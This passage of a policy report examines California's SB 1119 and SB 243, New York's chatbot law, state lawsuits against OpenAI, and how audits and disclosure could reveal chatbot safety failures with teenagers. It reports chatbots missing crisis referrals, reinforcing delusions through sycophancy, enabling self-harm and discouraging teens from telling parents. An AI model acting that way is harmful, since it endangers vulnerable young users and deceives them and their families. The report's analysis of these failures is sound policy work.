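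The test cannot show how often ChatGPT fails to refer real teenagers to help. The psychiatrists selected the 201 prompts because they called for help, whereas most teenagers' messages are about homework or entertainment. The missed referrals therefore do not mean that ChatGPT fails a quarter of its teenage users, or even a quarter of those in crisis. A real teenager might hint at her distress less clearly than a tester, making a missed referral more likely. She might also send ten messages and receive a hotline number in reply to the third, so its absence from the fourth would matter less.

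If a chatbot gave no practical help with self-harm in reply to 200 suitable prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A million or more people a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If each of them sent one such prompt, a 1.5% failure rate would mean about 15,000 dangerous replies a week.

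## What the law requires and who may check

OpenAI can rewrite the Model Spec at any time, and a reply that violates it is not illegal for that reason alone. When a legislature writes a similar rule into law, as California and New York have done, others can enforce it against the company. A state can also treat a company's safety promise as a claim about its product and ask a court to decide whether the claim is true.

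### California's SB 1119

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

The law covers "companion chatbots", a term from an earlier California law, SB 243. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that these are AI systems that converse in ordinary language and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion, but the law is named after a ChatGPT user, so it presumably covers ChatGPT.

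Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the operator (the company that offers the chatbot) can either rely mainly on age data from the user's operating system or app store, or give every user the children's protections. The age data should stop some children from passing as adults by typing an earlier birth year into the chatbot, but it won't help if someone entered the wrong age when setting up the phone.

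Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, summarize its test results for each kind of harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. An operator that relied only on public tests must explain why it ran no others.

The operator must have a crisis protocol for self-harm that includes referrals to a hotline or text line. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or to eat in a disordered way. This clause does not mention enabling, so a neutral answer to a question about self-harm methods might not violate it, though it would break OpenAI's rule. However, another section of the law requires a protocol against self-harm content for users of all ages.

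The law mentions neither delusions nor mania, but some of its provisions address parts of the problem. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from flattering children disproportionately, claiming to be conscious or trying to discourage a child from telling an adult about a health concern. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, and children can chat for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits. These limits could help an elated child who is awake at four in the morning more than any rule about wording. But a chatbot could calmly agree with a girl that her teachers are sending her coded messages without breaking any of these specific rules.

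The general definition of harm may also fail to cover a child who is already losing touch with reality. It includes severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child", so a company could argue that harm to her doesn't count. Physical and financial harm have no such limit. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's mania and he followed its advice to spend his mother's savings, the law might cover the lost money more clearly than the encouragement.

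Under the final text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It may skip the parent if telling them would put the child at risk of serious harm. This duty to alert parents is weaker than the news coverage suggested. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it has a separate duty to notify a parent where practicable.

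An operator that sends an alert must send it "as soon as practicable" and tell the child. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, one alert arrived three days late. The law sets no deadline in hours, so it is unclear whether such a delay would break it.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Prosecutors would have to show how many children the failure affected, and most of the evidence is in the company's logs. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages.

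### What an auditor may see

SB 1119 requires an independent audit of existing chatbots by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. A user who was 15 when Newsom signed the law will be 17 or 18 by the first deadline. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could include the makers of some smaller companion apps.

| Who | Access under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
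| Auditor | Documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, possibly with limits on copying and note-taking |
| Attorney General | The company's summary of the audit; the full report on request, for cause and with some redactions |
| Parents | No new right to see chats, but they can still request a child's data under California's privacy law |
| Public | The company's child safety policy and a high-level summary of the audit |

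The auditor checks whether the company has adopted suitable policies and followed them, and describes how it tested its safeguards. The law does not require the auditor to read conversations or calculate a violation rate, so a company with thorough paperwork could pass even if its chatbot often violates the bans. An auditor could argue that chat logs count as necessary documentation. Some logs will exist, because operators must keep records of certain self-harm conversations for at least three years. Even with these logs, the auditor would face the sampling problems that make rare violations hard to count.

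A second weakness is the timing of audits. Between the audits due every two years, a new one is required only if the company's own risk assessment finds that an update increases the risk to children. OpenAI, for example, could have cited its live results for GPT-5.6 Sol to argue that the risk had not increased, even though the model scored worse in simulated long conversations.

Newsom had signed a companion law, AB 1405, a day earlier. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must register with the state and may not audit a subject they had material responsibility for at the company within the previous 12 months. The auditor must also tell the company about any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Information about these gaps would be very useful to outsiders, but neither law clearly requires the company to publish it.

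AB 1405 also affects which of the two versions of SB 1119's audit section applies. Because AB 1405 became law, the version without a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury should apply. Official summaries of SB 1119 still mention that certification.

Earlier versions of the law, which CalMatters (2026) reprints, were stricter. They included a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and they required the Attorney General to publish an annual report on the audits. The final law has neither provision. The annual report would have let parents compare companies, which is hard to do from each company's summary of its own audit.

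### SB 243 and New York's laws

SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and requires them to publish details of the protocol. According to EPIC's summary, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation.

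SB 1119 deletes the three duties to known minors and replaces them with its own. The bill sets no start date for the deletion, so the old duties should end on 1 January 2027 under California's usual timetable, six months before the new protections begin. Unless legislators fix this, California will have fewer specific rules on chatbots and minors in the first half of 2027 than it does now.

SB 243 also requires companies to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The reports must include the companies' protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the office must post data from the reports online (BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025)).

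New York has required crisis protocols for AI companions since 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, which bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features from 1 January 2027. Its definition covers almost any general chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, which almost certainly includes ChatGPT.

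| | SB 243 | SB 1119 | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Protocol and crisis referrals | Reasonable measures against encouragement; crisis protocol | No promoting or facilitating it |
| Delusions and mania | Not named | Not named; limits on flattery, memory and time | Not named; ban on flattery and sycophancy |
| Outside checks | Annual reports | Audits every two years | Public complaints to the Attorney General |
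| Who can sue | People harmed | Prosecutors; children harmed and their parents | Attorney General |

The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) comes closer to OpenAI's bans than California's does. It forbids replies that "facilitate" self-harm, which covers practical help given in a neutral tone. It also forbids sycophancy but doesn't define it. If courts read the word to include agreement at the expense of accuracy, confirming a delusion would be a violation even if the chatbot didn't flatter the user.

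New York is also stricter about age. An operator can accept a user's own statement that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. In the Institute's tests, stating an age of 19 was enough to get the adult version, but that will no longer work for a teenager in New York.

One provision of New York's law could make teenagers less safe. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. OpenAI's safety summaries use this kind of information. If a girl writes that her cousin will take her dog, which may be a veiled goodbye, ChatGPT could not consider her message from last week about being a burden. California's limit on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's does not. Another provision bans unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct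 response. Asking the girl whether she is thinking of suicide is probably a direct response, but a cautious company might train its chatbot to ask less often. The Attorney General can issue rules under the law and should address both problems.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, thinks several of the categories are broad or undefined. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a warm reply to a lonely child could count as either.

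The breadth of New York's ban makes violations easier to prove. California's law requires companies to take reasonable measures, so one bad reply proves little. In New York, a single saved conversation could be enough, and a parent can send it to the Attorney General. But complaints can't show how often such replies occur, and conversations that only the child has seen will go unreported.

### Safety promises as claims

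State consumer-protection laws forbid companies from misleading customers about their products. A state that sues under these laws usually has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them, but it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa accuses OpenAI of hurting children and lying to the state's residents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they share with it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids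 and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry and that no system can be perfect.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing what the company tells parents about its controls. According to PPC Land, it also cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised "always-on teen safety protections". No court has yet decided whether claims like these were deceptive.

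The wording of a promise affects how easily a state can disprove it. A single unprotected teenage account would contradict a promise of "always-on" protection. OpenAI has also described its safeguards for teenagers as designed to reduce exposure to self-harm content. To disprove that, a state would have to show that the safeguards often fail or were never likely to work. Such lawsuits may therefore lead companies to promise less. In the worst case, a company might stop publishing detailed rules, and outside testers would lose the standard they test against.

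The lawsuits could still reveal more about compliance than any of the new laws. A state that gets past the early motions can demand internal test results, records of flagged conversations and messages between staff. Much of this may stay sealed, and the case could settle before the public sees any of it. In August 2026, during a trial over social media and teenagers, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion and a promise of stronger safety measures.

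In December 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes their letter as a demand for more quality control and stronger safeguards. The attorneys general also wanted independent audits by people free to publish their findings without the company's approval, which is more than California later required. Unlike the new laws, the letter mentions delusions, but it applies the word to what chatbots write rather than what users believe. The letter had no legal force, but Bird, who joined it, sued OpenAI ten months later. Several states have also been investigating how ChatGPT interacts with young users and whether its safeguards work, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s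 impact on children and vulnerable users*.

### Federal inquiries and bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children. Such an inquiry lets it order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. The FTC can therefore ask for violation rates that no outsider has seen, but it does not have to publish what it learns.

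Congress has done much less. Senators introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A year later, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*).

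### Which policies would make violations easier to find

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favors a legal duty of care. A company would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and a court would decide whether it had. This duty could cover delusions and mania without naming them, and would also apply to harms nobody has listed yet. Companies object that they can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable.

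A duty of care would reveal violations mainly after someone had been hurt. The family would need to find the conversations and either pay a lawyer or find one willing to risk going unpaid. Many bad replies would never reach a court because the teenager told nobody about them. The duty would lead a careful company to test more, to show that it had been careful, but a cynical one might test less because a bad result would prove that it knew of the danger. Combining the duty with compulsory tests, as the earlier version of SB 1119 did, would reduce the temptation to avoid testing.

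The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, prefers targeted safeguards and transparency. Its approach costs less and leaves teenagers with a useful tool. Whether it helps anyone find violations depends on what companies must disclose. A published crisis protocol adds little to the Model Spec, because both describe what a company intends to do. Neither California nor New York requires companies to disclose a monthly violation rate, which would help more than any other proposal so far if it had a common definition and an auditor could check it against the logs.

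Other proposals would keep minors from using companion chatbots. In 2025 California's legislature passed *AB 1064*, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Since no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never do this, the bill might have kept minors off nearly all companion chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed it and promised a bill that would let young people use AI safely.

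The argument for excluding minors is that nobody has shown that these products are safe for children, and society does not usually let children test products. Checking whether any teenagers are using a chatbot would also be simpler than checking how well it behaves with them. But a company that officially has no young users has little reason to study how its chatbot treats them. SB 1119 already has this weakness. An operator that bans minors must publish how it checks ages, but it is exempt from the crisis protocol for children and from the audits. No auditor has to find out how many children get in anyway, and those children would be using the adult version.

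Free-speech objections apply to all of these policies, though not equally. The First Amendment limits the government's power to decide what people may write and read, and teenagers have rights under it too. New York's ban on replies framed as personal opinions looks especially vulnerable, because it singles out a kind of content and a court may find it vague. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument about a California law that restricts social media for under-16s, signed on the same day as SB 1119. Lecher quotes the group's warning that the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". A teenager who can't safely ask her parents about abuse or sexuality could lose just as much if chatbots became too restricted to answer.

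Supporters of the bans argue that a chatbot is a product, and that helping a child to hurt himself is not an opinion. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at an early stage, to treat it as such.

Rules that require disclosure don't restrict conversations, but they can still be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the part of another California law that required online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The court thought this requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions on a disputed subject. A requirement to publish a measured violation rate might fare better because companies would be reporting a fact, but they would probably argue that deciding what counts as a violation is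 a matter of opinion.
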